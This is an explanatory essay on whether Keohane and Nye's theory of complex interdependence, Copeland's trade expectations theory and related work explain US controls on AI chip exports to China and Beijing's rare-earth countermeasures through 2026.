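# Complex interdependence and the decoupling of AI supply chains

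## What Keohane and Nye argued, and how the AI chip trade compares

Complex interdependence is a model of international relations that the American political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye set out in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). In the model, societies have many kinds of contact with one another, governments put no single issue permanently above the rest, and they do not use military force against each other. Relations between the United States and Canada come close to this model, unlike past relations between the United States and the Soviet Union.

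Semiconductors have brought the model back into policy debate. In October 2022 the United States began to cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI). A Taiwanese company makes most of those chips in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States arms. Some critics draw on Keohane and Nye to argue that the American policy removes one of China's reasons to keep the peace.

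People on both sides of that debate often conflate three claims. The first is that trade prevents war, because war would destroy the gains from trade. The second is that unequal dependence gives power to whichever side could more easily do without the relationship. The third is that a country may go to war because it fears losing its trade. Keohane and Nye argued at length for the second claim. They did not argue that trade prevents war, and they gave only a few lines to wars that economic pressure provokes.

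### Realism turned upside down

Keohane and Nye built their model by reversing three assumptions of realism, the view that world politics is a struggle for power among states under a constant threat of war.

Realists treat states as coherent units and the only actors that matter much. Keohane and Nye instead suppose that societies are connected through many channels. Foreign ministries deal with each other formally, but officials in other ministries, such as finance, also deal directly with their foreign counterparts and sometimes join forces with them against colleagues at home. Banks, companies and scientists also deal with each other across borders without any government directing them.

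Realists also rank issues, with military security ("high politics") above trade, money and the environment ("low politics"). Complex interdependence has no such ranking, so the issue that leads the agenda depends on the moment and on who inside each country is pushing for it. The line between domestic and foreign policy also blurs.

Realists also hold that force is a usable and effective tool of policy. Under complex interdependence, governments do not use force against one another, though they may well need it against outsiders. For example, allies can argue over tariffs without considering force, even when force decides much of their relationship with a rival. Keohane and Nye would say that only the tariff dispute meets this condition.

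The absence of force is therefore part of the definition. Keohane and Nye asked what politics would look like among governments that had already stopped threatening each other. They did not argue that trade would produce peace. Anyone who concludes from the book that the United States and China will not fight because they trade heavily has mistaken an assumption of the model for its result.

Keohane and Nye's reasons for thinking that force had become less useful had little to do with trade. Ten years after the book, they reviewed its argument and reception in *Power and Interdependence revisited* (1987), which a Turkish journal later published as *Güç ve Karşılıklı Bağımlılığı Yeniden Ele Almak*. The article repeats four reasons why force had more drawbacks for major states than before: the risk of nuclear escalation, resistance by people in poor or weak countries, the doubtful effect of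 force on economic goals, and public opposition at home to the human suffering it causes. Only the third reason is economic. Keohane and Nye add that public opinion does little to restrain authoritarian governments, which plainly matters for China.

Realism and complex interdependence are both ideal types, meaning deliberately simplified models to compare real cases against. Most real cases lie somewhere between the two. *The old IPE and the new* (Keohane, 2009), a look back at the early years of international political economy, likewise says that regions and issues varied in how close they came to either model. In the book, Keohane and Nye examined two issues, the oceans and international money, and two relationships, those of the United States with Canada and with Australia, from 1920 to 1970. The oceans and the relationship with Canada came closer to complex interdependence. Money was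 further from it because governments cared about it too much, and the relationship with Australia was further from it because of distance and security worries.

Keohane and Nye expected plenty of conflict even between countries whose relations came close to complex interdependence. They thought it would take new forms and might increase, because every tie that brings benefits also exposes each side to the other's decisions. They also accepted that if an issue became a matter of life and death, as some people in the 1970s thought oil might, force could become decisive again and realist assumptions would fit better.

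### Dependence as a source of power

The book's opening chapter is about "interdependence", which Keohane and Nye insist is a much broader term than "complex interdependence", though readers often miss the distinction. It covers any situation in which countries, or actors in different countries, have costly effects on each other. A country that imports all its oil depends on those imports far more than one that imports perfume and furs of the same value. Two nuclear rivals are also interdependent in this sense, since each can destroy the other.

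Keohane and Nye divide dependence into sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is how fast and how badly a change abroad hurts a country before it changes its policies. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after the country has changed its policies and turned to the best alternatives it has. In their example, two countries each import 35 percent of their oil. When the price jumps, both suffer about equally at first, so they look equally sensitive. But if one can switch to domestic sources at moderate cost and the other has no substitute, the second is much more vulnerable. Import share alone is therefore not enough to judge a country's vulnerability.

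The same reasoning applies to any material or product. A large share of imports shows that a cut-off would hurt at first, but judging vulnerability requires knowing how long replacing the supply would take and how much it would cost.

Keohane and Nye call lopsided dependence asymmetrical interdependence. It gives the less dependent side a bargaining advantage, because that side can threaten to change or end the relationship and would lose less by doing so. Asymmetries in vulnerability give more power than asymmetries in sensitivity, since a country that is merely sensitive can change its policies to escape the pressure. Military power ranks above both. The table below simplifies the book's ranking.

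| Source of power | What gives one side the advantage | Strength | Cost of use | When governments use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military force | Lower costs of fighting | Highest | Highest | In extreme situations, or against weak opponents |
| Vulnerability | Better alternatives if the tie breaks | Middle | Middle | Between adversaries, or when rules no longer bind |
| Sensitivity | Smaller losses under existing policies | Lowest | Lowest | In the short run, or when rules do bind |

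A government usually has to give up more to use a stronger tool, so it has reason to choose the weakest one that will work. Military force can defeat economic pressure, but a government may have to give up a great deal to use it, and Keohane and Nye see no guarantee that it will work better for a given purpose.

The ranking also creates a danger, because a government that is losing a contest over vulnerability may move it to the military level, where it might do better. Keohane and Nye mention the American embargo on Japan before Pearl Harbor as an example. They also expected milder responses, and warned that a government that exploits another's dependence should expect a counter-strategy.

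### What the authors changed in 1987

By 1987 Keohane and Nye were tired that many readers had paid little attention to their warning, at the start of their second chapter, that complex interdependence was an ideal type. The political scientist Robert Art had attributed to theorists of interdependence the view that nations with intertwined economies cannot use force on each other. Keohane and Nye reply that some liberal writers may think so but that they do not, and they note that Art later acknowledged in print that he had misinterpreted them. They also reject the idea that complex interdependence is bound to be the future of world politics.

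Keohane and Nye conceded part of their argument about power. The political scientist Harrison Wagner had argued that being the less dependent side is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. It is not necessary because a weak country that cares intensely about one issue can get its way by giving up a great deal on others. It is not sufficient because the terms of an existing relationship already reflect each side's bargaining strength, so even the stronger side must give something up to get more, and it may decide the gain isn't worth it. Keohane and Nye accepted both points but still held that lopsided dependence can be a resource, one that makes influence possible without ensuring it. This is a weaker claim than people often make about chips.

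Keohane and Nye also acknowledge in the article that complex interdependence was not much of a theory. They call it a thought experiment about politics with the realist assumptions reversed. They also admit that they had defined the model partly by the goals governments pursue and the tools they use, so it is circular to say that complex interdependence changes those goals and tools. That left the model to explain only how issues get onto the agenda and what part international organisations play.

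Keohane and Nye's most damaging admission is that their book largely left out domestic politics. Without an account of how a country defines its interests, it is hard to explain why a relationship moves towards one pole or the other. A trade that both governments treated as ordinary business can become a security matter because opinion in one capital has shifted, and the 1977 framework cannot predict that shift.

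### The chip chain and the controls of October 2022

Making an advanced AI chip involves firms in several countries, and some stages are chokepoints because they depend on one or a very few firms that are hard to replace. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading chips, largely with American design software. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Japanese firms supply much of the silicon and most of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures most of the leading chips. South Korean firms supply much of the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

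On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China equipment for making advanced chips, or AI chips above set performance levels. It said it would refuse most of these licences by default. The rules also cover many chips that foreign factories, including TSMC's, make with American technology, and American citizens and residents need a licence to help Chinese plants produce advanced chips.

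### Many channels, under licence

The chip trade comes closer to meeting the condition of many channels of contact than either of the other two. For years Nvidia sold its processors to Chinese internet companies with little involvement from either government, and Chinese firms sent their own designs to TSMC. Companies remained active after the controls began. Within weeks of the October rules, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a modified chip that stayed under the limits, and Washington had to tighten the limits a year later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has publicly argued against parts of US policy. The United States also needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their firms' equipment, which took months of negotiation.

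However, complex interdependence, as Keohane and Nye define it, requires both a large number of contacts and that states do not monopolise them. Export licensing makes what had been a private sale depend on government approval, and in 2025 Beijing pressed Chinese companies to avoid some of the Nvidia products that Washington still allowed. The channels exist, but governments on both sides now decide much of what may pass through them.

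### Is security always on top?

American officials justified the 2022 controls by citing weapons development, military planning and surveillance. This put security (high politics) ahead of commerce (low politics), which looks like the realist ranking of issues.

Events in 2025 suggest that the US government does not always rank security above commerce. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with existing export rules, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion. The administration reversed the decision in July, while the two governments were bargaining over Chinese exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, motors and missiles. In August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue in return for allowing the sales.

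Trading chips for rare earths is compatible with either realism or complex interdependence, so it does not establish that the ranking of issues has disappeared. In their 1987 article, Keohane and Nye concede that they had wrongly discussed bargaining across issues as if it belonged mainly to complex interdependence, when Washington and Moscow had linked economic and security questions throughout their rivalry. The H20 episode does show that American agencies and companies disagree about what the national interest in chips is. Keohane and Nye describe a similar quarrel in a hypothetical case where a government gives up exports by withholding nuclear equipment to prevent the spread of weapons, and the officials responsible for exports object.

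### Force

The condition about force is not met. China has never renounced using force to take Taiwan, and a 2005 law authorises "non-peaceful means" in some circumstances. In August 2022, two months before the chip controls, Chinese forces fired missiles into the waters around the island after a visit by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and keeps open the possibility of fighting for it, and the American and Chinese militaries plan for war against each other.

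A defender of the model could reply that Keohane and Nye apply the condition about military force issue by issue. Neither government has threatened force over export licences, and both have used licences, tariffs and limits on minerals in the chip dispute. Force may therefore be irrelevant to this dispute, as it is to a tariff dispute between allies, even though it matters elsewhere.

The location of the factories weakens this reply. The most important plants are on the island the two countries might fight over, so a war over sovereignty would also be a war over the chip supply. The "silicon shield" argument holds that the world's need for those plants protects the island. This is disputed, but even the argument itself assumes that an attack is possible. The book's exception for matters of life and death also applies, because leaders who come to believe that advanced AI will decide the military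 balance have reason to see chips as such a matter.

### Where the book fits best

The book's opening chapter on power describes the dispute better than its model of complex interdependence does. Washington is exploiting an adversary's vulnerability in a field where neither side treats the trade rules as binding, which almost exactly matches the middle row of the book's table. How much power this gives Washington depends on China's alternatives. Losing Nvidia's best chips hurt Chinese AI companies quickly, which is what Keohane and Nye call sensitivity. Their vulnerability is the harm that remains once Huawei's processors, Chinese foundries and more efficient software have filled as much of the gap as they can, and it changes as those substitutes improve.

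The dependence also runs the other way. China refines most of the world's rare earths and gallium, and after the controls it began requiring export licences for several such materials, a counter-strategy of the kind Keohane and Nye had told readers to expect. American companies also depend on TSMC plants within range of Chinese missiles. No single figure can show which side is less dependent, because the answer differs between chips, minerals and factories, and depends on how long each side would have to hold out.

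Keohane has since acknowledged that theories of asymmetrical interdependence, including his own, assumed a hierarchy with rich Western countries at the top. He expected this assumption to keep hampering scholars' understanding as power moved towards Asia. While the oil importers of the 1970s could look for another supplier or burn less, China can try to build the whole chip supply chain at home, and an embargo gives it a reason to pay for the attempt.

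## The case that decoupling makes war more likely

Decoupling could raise the risk of war in two ways. A country that has already lost trade with another has one less reason to keep the peace. A country that still depends on trade, but expects others to cut it off, may decide to fight before the loss weakens it. Two American political scientists have made these arguments, Thomas Christensen the first and Dale Copeland the second, and their advice on chips partly conflicts.

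### Lost restraint

In *Mutually Assured Disruption*, Christensen (2023) argues that shared production is one major reason East Asia has had no war between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979. China's rapid rise, competing claims to the same islands and bitter memories of earlier wars could all have led to war. In 1993 the political scientist Aaron Friedberg judged East Asia more prone to conflict than Europe, partly because its countries traded so little with each other. Companies then spread the making of single products across China, Japan, Taiwan and their neighbours.

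Production spread across countries should restrain governments more than ordinary trade does. A firm that exports finished goods loses customers when trade stops, but a firm that assembles parts from five countries may have to close its factory. Helen Milner found in the 1980s that companies with foreign suppliers no longer wanted tariffs, and Christensen extends her point from trade disputes to war. He uses "complex economic interdependence" to mean these dense production ties, not Keohane and Nye's model.

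The claim that supply chains helped keep the peace in East Asia can't be tested against a history without them, and Christensen accepts that it is difficult to prove. American alliances and nuclear weapons could also explain the peace. China's navy was too weak to take Taiwan for most of the period, and the first decade of peace came before most of the integration. The record of peace has also weakened since the article appeared, because Thailand and Cambodia fought along their border for five days in July 2025. Dozens of people died, which is far fewer than the thousand battle deaths scholars usually require before they call a conflict a war.

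### Why a threat must be conditional

Christensen's argument about policy is stronger than his argument about history. It rests on the distinction between brute force and coercion that the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *Arms and Influence* (1966). A landlord who changes the locks uses brute force, because nothing the tenant does will matter any more. Threatening eviction unless the rent arrives is coercion. Coercion needs a credible assurance as well as a credible threat, because the threat works only if the tenant believes that paying will prevent the eviction.

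In these terms the chip controls of October 2022 are brute force. They are meant to keep China weaker than it would otherwise be, and no near-term improvement in Chinese behaviour would have persuaded the Biden administration to lift them. Christensen calls this economic warfare rather than a sanction, but he accepts it. The United States had long withheld a few military technologies, such as equipment for making jet engines, even when relations were good. He also credits the administration with diplomatic skill in bringing allies into the chip embargo.

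He objects to broad decoupling because it would weaken a threat that helps deter an attack on Taiwan. The United States and its allies can threaten to cut China off from their markets if it attacks. If they cut China off anyway, or if Beijing comes to believe that they will, China has less to lose by attacking. Deterrence also requires Washington to assure Beijing that it will not support Taiwanese independence if Beijing refrains from force.

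Officials described the controls as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict rules for a few technologies. On Christensen's reasoning, the range of technologies covered matters more than the strictness of the rules. But advanced chips matter to far more of the economy than jet engines do, and he reports that many in China already see the controls as an attempt to hold back the country's whole economy. He also thinks China has arguably done the most to weaken the economic ties, through a drive for self-reliance that began around 2006. American restraint could slow the resulting loss of leverage but not stop it.

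Beijing learned from the 2025 bargain over Nvidia's H20 chip that some chip controls are negotiable. But it offered minerals in return, so the episode gave China no new reason to leave Taiwan alone.

### China's restraint over Russia

Christensen's best evidence for deterrence by trade comes from the war in Ukraine. China was able to arm Russia after the invasion of February 2022 and had a reason to, since Xi Jinping does not want Vladimir Putin to fall. Yet by 2023 China had not sold Russia weapons in large numbers. Christensen attributes this almost entirely to fear of sanctions. Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, had threatened to cripple Chinese chip factories, including those making ordinary chips with American equipment, if China helped Russia's military.

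Three years later, the restraint looks narrower. *China's Support for Russia* (Deryugina and Shepotylo, 2026) found that Beijing has still not openly transferred arms, but that Chinese factories supply the machine tools, microelectronics and drone components that Russia's arms industry can no longer buy from the West. The *China-Russia Fact Sheet* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026) also includes reports that China provided satellite images for Russian strikes. *EU says China trained Russian troops* (Bermingham, 2026) reported that Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, had cited verified accounts of China training Russian forces.

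The timing of China's exports to Russia supports Christensen's logic better than their total does. They fell sharply in the spring of 2022 and then recovered, and in the year to June 2026 they were about twice their 2019–2021 average. Deryugina and Shepotylo think Chinese firms pulled back to see how the West would respond, then returned when the penalties they feared did not come. China had a great deal to lose, since Russia accounted for only 3.6 percent of its goods trade in 2025, while the EU alone bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods. Dependence on Western markets seems to have restrained China while the threat of penalties was believable, but much less afterwards.

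China also appears to withhold some support from Russia for reasons other than fear of sanctions. Maggard (2026), in *A Marriage of Convenience?*, concludes that Beijing appears to limit joint work on advanced weapons when the work does not serve China's technological ambitions, but agrees that China needs Western markets more than it needs Russia. In November 2026, dekoder reported in *Keine China-Drohnen mehr für Putin?* that China had introduced export controls on certain drone parts. If Beijing enforces them against Russia, it will again have expanded what it withholds.

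### Fear of being cut off

Liberals hold that a country that depends on trade will avoid war because it has more to lose. Realists reply that such a country is vulnerable and may fight to secure what it needs. In *Economic Interdependence and War*, Copeland (1996) proposes trade expectations theory, which holds that either side can be right, depending on whether leaders expect the trade to continue.

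Copeland first redefines dependence. Suppose that a country's economy would produce 100 units without trade and 110 with it. To trade, the country specialises, for example by building factories that run on imported oil. If its partner then cuts it off, output falls to 85, which is 15 units less than if it had never traded. Its dependence is 25 units, the 10 it gains from trade plus those 15. Copeland criticises liberals for neglecting the 15 and realists for neglecting the 10.

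The level of dependence alone does not tell a government whether to fight. It also has to estimate how likely the trade is to last. In an example with invented numbers, continued trade is worth 100 to a government, being cut off is worth minus 60, and war is worth minus 10. If *p* is the chance that trade continues, then:

value of peace = 100*p* − 60(1 − *p*) = 160*p* − 60

At a 90 percent chance of continued access, peace is worth 84 and war makes no sense. At 30 percent, peace is worth minus 12, which is worse than war. War is always a loss, but below about 31 percent it is the smaller loss, so the government chooses it. The government may still be receiving every shipment when it decides to attack.

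Other assumptions move the switching point:

| Case | Trade continues | Cut off | War | War is the better choice when the chance of access is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | −60 | −10 | Below about 31 percent |
| War is more costly | 100 | −60 | −40 | Below 12.5 percent |
| Good substitutes exist | 100 | −5 | −10 | Never |

Military deterrence and access to trade can therefore both discourage an attack, and the danger is greatest when a country is still heavily dependent but has lost hope of keeping its access. A country that has finished building substitutes has little to fear from a cut-off. However, the last row holds the value of war fixed, while substitutes would raise it by softening the sanctions that follow an attack. They would reduce the fear that worries Copeland but also weaken the restraint that Christensen wants to preserve.

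The theory helps explain why Germany and Japan turned to war in the late 1930s, when they depended less on foreign supplies than they had in the 1920s. Their dependence had fallen a little, but their hope of open trade had fallen much further as the other powers retreated behind tariffs and imperial trading blocs.

Copeland (2022), in *When Trade Leads to War*, applied the theory to Taiwan six weeks before the October controls. He agreed with Christensen that fear of sanctions was already restraining Beijing. But he warned that if Chinese leaders came to expect Washington to cut off their access to Taiwanese chips, they might decide to take the island at once rather than accept long-term decline. That June, a prominent Chinese economist had said China should seize the island's chip plants if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Copeland advised Washington to assure Beijing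 that the chips would keep coming, even while withholding the Dutch machines used to make them.

The October rules went against that advice for the most advanced AI chips, including those TSMC made to Chinese designs, so Copeland's argument counts against controls that Christensen accepts. China has not attacked in the four years since, which is weak evidence that cutting off only the most advanced chips did not push Beijing past the switching point. The evidence is weak because China could still buy most other kinds of Taiwanese chip and nobody knows where the switching point lies.

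### The oil embargo of 1941

Both Copeland and his critics return to the American embargo on Japan. Japan had been fighting to conquer China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel and the best scrap metal in July 1940, and of all scrap iron and steel that autumn. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch authorities in the East Indies did the same, and within weeks Japan could buy almost no oil.

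Japan's oil reserves would last perhaps two years, and less in a major war, so each month of waiting weakened its navy. The United States wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina before trade resumed. On 7 December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while its forces seized Southeast Asia, including the Dutch oil fields.

Keohane and Nye cited this embargo when they warned that a government losing an economic contest may turn to force. The warning could also apply to China, which is far behind in advanced chips but has large forces close to Taiwan. Keohane and Nye added, however, that the drawbacks of using force had since become so great in many situations that a military strategy would be an act of desperation.

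The embargo was also a response to Japanese aggression. Jeffrey Record, in *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), describes Japan's choice that autumn as one between economic suffocation and surrendering its empire on the Asian mainland. He treats Japanese expansion as the root cause of the war but finds that both sides seriously miscalculated. Some historians believe that Roosevelt wanted a flexible restriction and that officials turned it into a total one. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy dating from just after the First World War.

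Japan's domestic politics matter as well. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) collects reviews of Copeland's 2015 book. Benjamin Fordham, the harshest reviewer, points out that assassinations and other pressures had left Japan with leaders so attached to its great-power status that they would start a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have given up the empire and kept the oil. In the worked example, this means that the value a government puts on war depends on who governs.

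Chip factories are also harder to capture and use than oil wells. Japan could hope to repair captured wells and run them with its own engineers, but TSMC's factories need foreign machines, parts and chemicals, and a war could destroy the factories themselves. Seizing Taiwan would probably not restore China's chip supply, although it might deny the chips to the United States. An attack therefore makes more sense as a way to weaken a rival than as a way to escape an embargo, while Copeland's comparison with 1941 depends mostly on the motive of escaping one.

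### Why trade did not prevent war in 1914

European trade had reached record levels when the First World War began, and Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers. Shortly before the war, Norman Angell had argued in *The Great Illusion* that conquest no longer paid. He did not claim that war was impossible, and he later took the disaster as proof that he had been right about war's futility. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance likewise blamed leaders who underestimated the cost of the war and expected it to end quickly. Copeland objects that this makes the liberal theory almost impossible to refute, since a liberal can blame any war between trading partners on leaders' mistakes.

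Copeland argues that German leaders attacked in 1914 because they expected to lose access to markets and raw materials. Trade had been high for thirty years, so dependence alone cannot explain why war came when it did, but a change in expectations might. Many historians give more weight to Austria's quarrel with Serbia and to German fear of Russia's growing army. Copeland's explanation also has a weakness like the one he finds in liberalism. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, complain that work of this kind does not explain how trade expectations follow from objective features of the international system. Without such a link, a scholar who knows a war happened can usually find some pessimism before it.

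The outbreak of war between major trading partners in 1914 is a warning against relying on trade alone to restrain states. Leaders who expect a short war will give less weight to the trade they stand to lose, and a Chinese government that believed it could take Taiwan within days might do the same.

### The statistical record

Statistical studies of trade and war usually look at pairs of countries year by year to test whether those that trade more have fewer militarised disputes, which range from threats of force to war. Bruce Russett and John Oneal did this in *Triangulating Peace* (2001) with more than a century of data ending in 1992. They measured each country's trade with the other as a share of its own economy and used the figure for the less dependent of the two. After controlling for distance, alliances, democracy and relative power, they found that an increase of one standard deviation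 in this figure was associated with a roughly 40 percent lower risk of dispute.

Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite result in *Economic Interdependence: A Path to Peace or a Source of Interstate Conflict?* (1996). She studied 14,341 yearly observations of country pairs from 1870 to 1938. Pairs with extensive economic ties had more disputes, although the ties made little difference to whether they went to war. The disagreement comes partly from measurement. Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade, so a country that trades very little but sells most of it to one neighbour counts as highly dependent. Her data also cover the years leading up to the First World War and the trade blocs of the 1930s.

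Later work has not settled the question. *The Trading Peace*, a teaching text with data for 1950 to 2014, presents the link between more trade and less war as well established. One objection it lists is that trade recovers quickly after a war, which makes the loss smaller than it looks. It is also uncertain whether trade causes peace or peace causes trade, because companies prefer to trade where they expect peace. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (2016), Jack Snyder's review of Copeland's book, finds considerable evidence for both the liberal and the realist claim.

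Copeland's book tests his theory on 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers from 1790 to 1991. He claims support for it in 86.7 percent of the cases he counts. Fordham replies that the sample contains only crises, wars and the years leading up to them, so it leaves out long friendships, such as that of Britain and the United States after 1896, where a peaceful effect of trade would appear.

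Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, in *Make Trade Not War?* (2008), studied conflicts from 1950 to 2000 and found that trade between two countries lowered their risk of war with each other, while each country's openness to the rest of the world raised it. They argue that a country with many other trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them. If they are right, finding suppliers outside China, which many governments prefer to full decoupling, would also remove some of the restraint on war.

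Even if trade clearly makes war more expensive for one country, the net effect on peace could go either way. Monteiro and Debs note that the country's opponent may become more willing to escalate, expecting it to back down. China's dependence on chips from Taiwan could make Beijing more cautious, but American dependence on the same factories could lead Beijing to expect that Washington would not risk them in a war.

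## The case for restricting the chip trade

Support for some export controls is compatible with Keohane and Nye's theory. *Not destined for war* (Nye, 2023), published a year after the October 2022 rules, called partial decoupling on security issues necessary but said total economic decoupling would be "prohibitively costly". Nye expected few American allies to join a total break, because China is the leading trade partner of more countries than the United States is. He did not mention chips or say which goods raise security issues, so he supported controls in principle without saying how broad they should be.

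People who want tighter controls argue that dependence on a rival is a liability, that advanced chips add to military power, and that control of a chokepoint gives leverage. These arguments do not all support the same policy. If chips strengthen China's armed forces, Washington should refuse to sell them, but it has to keep selling some if it wants to use the threat of a cutoff as leverage.

### Relative gains and military power

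Nye (2020), in *Power and Interdependence with China*, contrasted economists, who point out that both countries gain from trade, with strategists, who ask which country gains more because the difference shifts the balance of power. A chip sale can benefit both Nvidia and its Chinese customer and still look like a loss to a strategist if it narrows the American lead.

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Under this standard, Washington needs a justification to sell China even a chip that is two generations behind, which it could safely have sold under the old one.

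Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, makes the military argument in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023). He gives the example of Phytium, a Chinese company that worked on military supercomputing and had TSMC make its chips until Washington blacklisted it. Beijing can also require any Chinese company to serve the armed forces in secret, so Pottinger gives little weight to a buyer's promise of civilian use. At times, the Commerce Department reportedly had only two officers checking such promises in China.

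Most weapons do not need the newest chips. Pottinger himself notes that America's most advanced weapons systems run on 28-nanometre chips, a generation that dates from about 2011, and older ones. The military case against selling AI processors therefore rests mainly on what large computers can do, such as simulating weapons and training AI models. That argument is also hard to limit, because almost any large computer could do some military work.

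### Chokepoints as weapons

The best-known version of the leverage argument is *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Keohane and Nye had mostly compared two countries and asked which would lose less if they stopped trading. Farrell and Newman look at the whole network of trade among many countries. Such networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining the hub that others already use.

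A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist funds. In 2012, American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

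This builds on asymmetrical interdependence, because the advantage still goes to the side with better alternatives. A country that loses one supplier can normally turn to another, but not if every supplier relies on the same hub, which can cut the country off from all of them at once. Washington can forbid TSMC from selling chips to a Chinese company, even though neither company is American, because TSMC's factories use American equipment. The many private channels that Keohane and Nye describe can thus become tools of government.

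The chip supply chain is harder to use as a weapon than the dollar, which a single government issues. *The Illusion of Controls* (Foreign Affairs, 2023) used semiconductors to illustrate how hard it is to weaponize a supply chain. Dutch and Japanese firms control some of the most important stages of the chain, so American export controls have gaps unless their governments cooperate.

### Keeping China an importer

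Pottinger asks whether the United States and its partners should restrict chipmaking tools, including less advanced ones, so that China has to keep importing chips. If China still needed foreign chips, it would have more to lose from a war over Taiwan. This reasoning uses the commercial peace argument to support controls, since it treats Chinese dependence as a restraint that Beijing is trying to escape.

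Beijing's plans give this argument some support. A 2014 government guideline set a target of meeting 70 percent of China's chip demand from domestic production by 2025, and a later target was 80 percent by 2030. In 2020 Xi Jinping said China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, creating "a powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against anyone who cut off its supplies. Pottinger compares the danger to the OPEC oil cartel. He worries less about China buying chips than about China dominating their production and then cutting off democracies.

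His proposals cover much more than AI processors. He would stop sales of equipment for making chips in the 16- to 28-nanometre range, which go into cars and consumer electronics. He would also restrict the older Dutch lithography machines that print them, and parts such as vacuum systems and power supplies that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. He accepts that this could cost Western firms a great deal and slow progress in chips worldwide.

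Copeland also favoured withholding Dutch machines, but he paired this with an assurance to Beijing about chips. Pottinger says much less about assurance. Changing the invented numbers used earlier to illustrate Copeland's theory shows why this difference matters.

Suppose that Chinese leaders value Taiwan enough for war to be worth 20 to them if China makes its own chips, but minus 40 if it still imports chips and would lose them. Continued trade is worth 100 in either case. Being cut off in peacetime is worth minus 5 with domestic chips and minus 60 without them. If *p* is the chance that trade continues, war is the better choice when:

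- China makes its own chips: 105*p* − 5 < 20, so *p* is below about 24 percent
- China imports its chips: 160*p* − 60 < −40, so *p* is below 12.5 percent

Dependence makes war less attractive in this example, as Pottinger hopes. But the controls may also convince Beijing that trade is ending. If they lower its estimate of *p* from 30 percent to 10 percent, they cause a war. Pottinger's plan therefore needs a believable promise of continued sales, which is hard to make while restricting the equipment used to make ordinary chips. He also concedes that semiconductors are unlikely to be a primary factor in a decision to invade.

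### Beijing's countermeasures

The counter-strategy that Keohane and Nye would have expected from China came mostly in minerals.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to August 2023 | Restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Requires export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some chips and optical systems |
| October to December 2023 | Tightens the limits on AI chips | Requires licences for some graphite, used in batteries |
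| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory and blacklists about 140 more organisations | Bans sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs, then stops sales of Nvidia's H20 | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September to October 2025 | Extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Announces controls on five more rare earths and on some foreign goods containing Chinese ones |
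| November 2025 | Suspends the ownership rule for a year | Suspends the October controls and the ban on the three minerals for about a year |

Beijing took almost nine months to announce its response to the October 2022 rules, but only one day to respond to those of December 2024. It also copied the American method by claiming authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, as Washington does with goods made abroad using American technology. Pottinger had recommended the ownership rule in 2023 to close a loophole. Washington adopted it two years later, and Beijing announced its widest controls ten days after that.

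Chip controls did not cause every Chinese measure. China introduced the licensing requirements of April 2025 in response to American tariffs and before the halt in H20 sales, although Gardels, in *Stubborn Interdependence*, presents them as a reply to that halt. Xi had called for this kind of leverage two years before the October 2022 rules. If the United States had shown restraint, Beijing might have used this leverage later, but it would probably have built it anyway.

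Gardels took the exchange of H20 chips for rare earths as a sign that neither country could do without the other. The truce since then has been less stable than that suggests. Donald Trump and Xi met in May 2026 but did not replace it with a permanent deal. When they met again in Washington in September, the United States obtained only a short extension, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after a third meeting that November.

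China's pause on its October 2025 controls now runs to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives 27 January as the new end date for the suspension of restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony. The licences for the first seven rare earths never lapsed. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that they cover dysprosium and terbium, which the strongest magnets need.

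### American licences in December 2026

The United States still bans sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China but has loosened its rules for chips a step below. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) dates the change to December 2025, when Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

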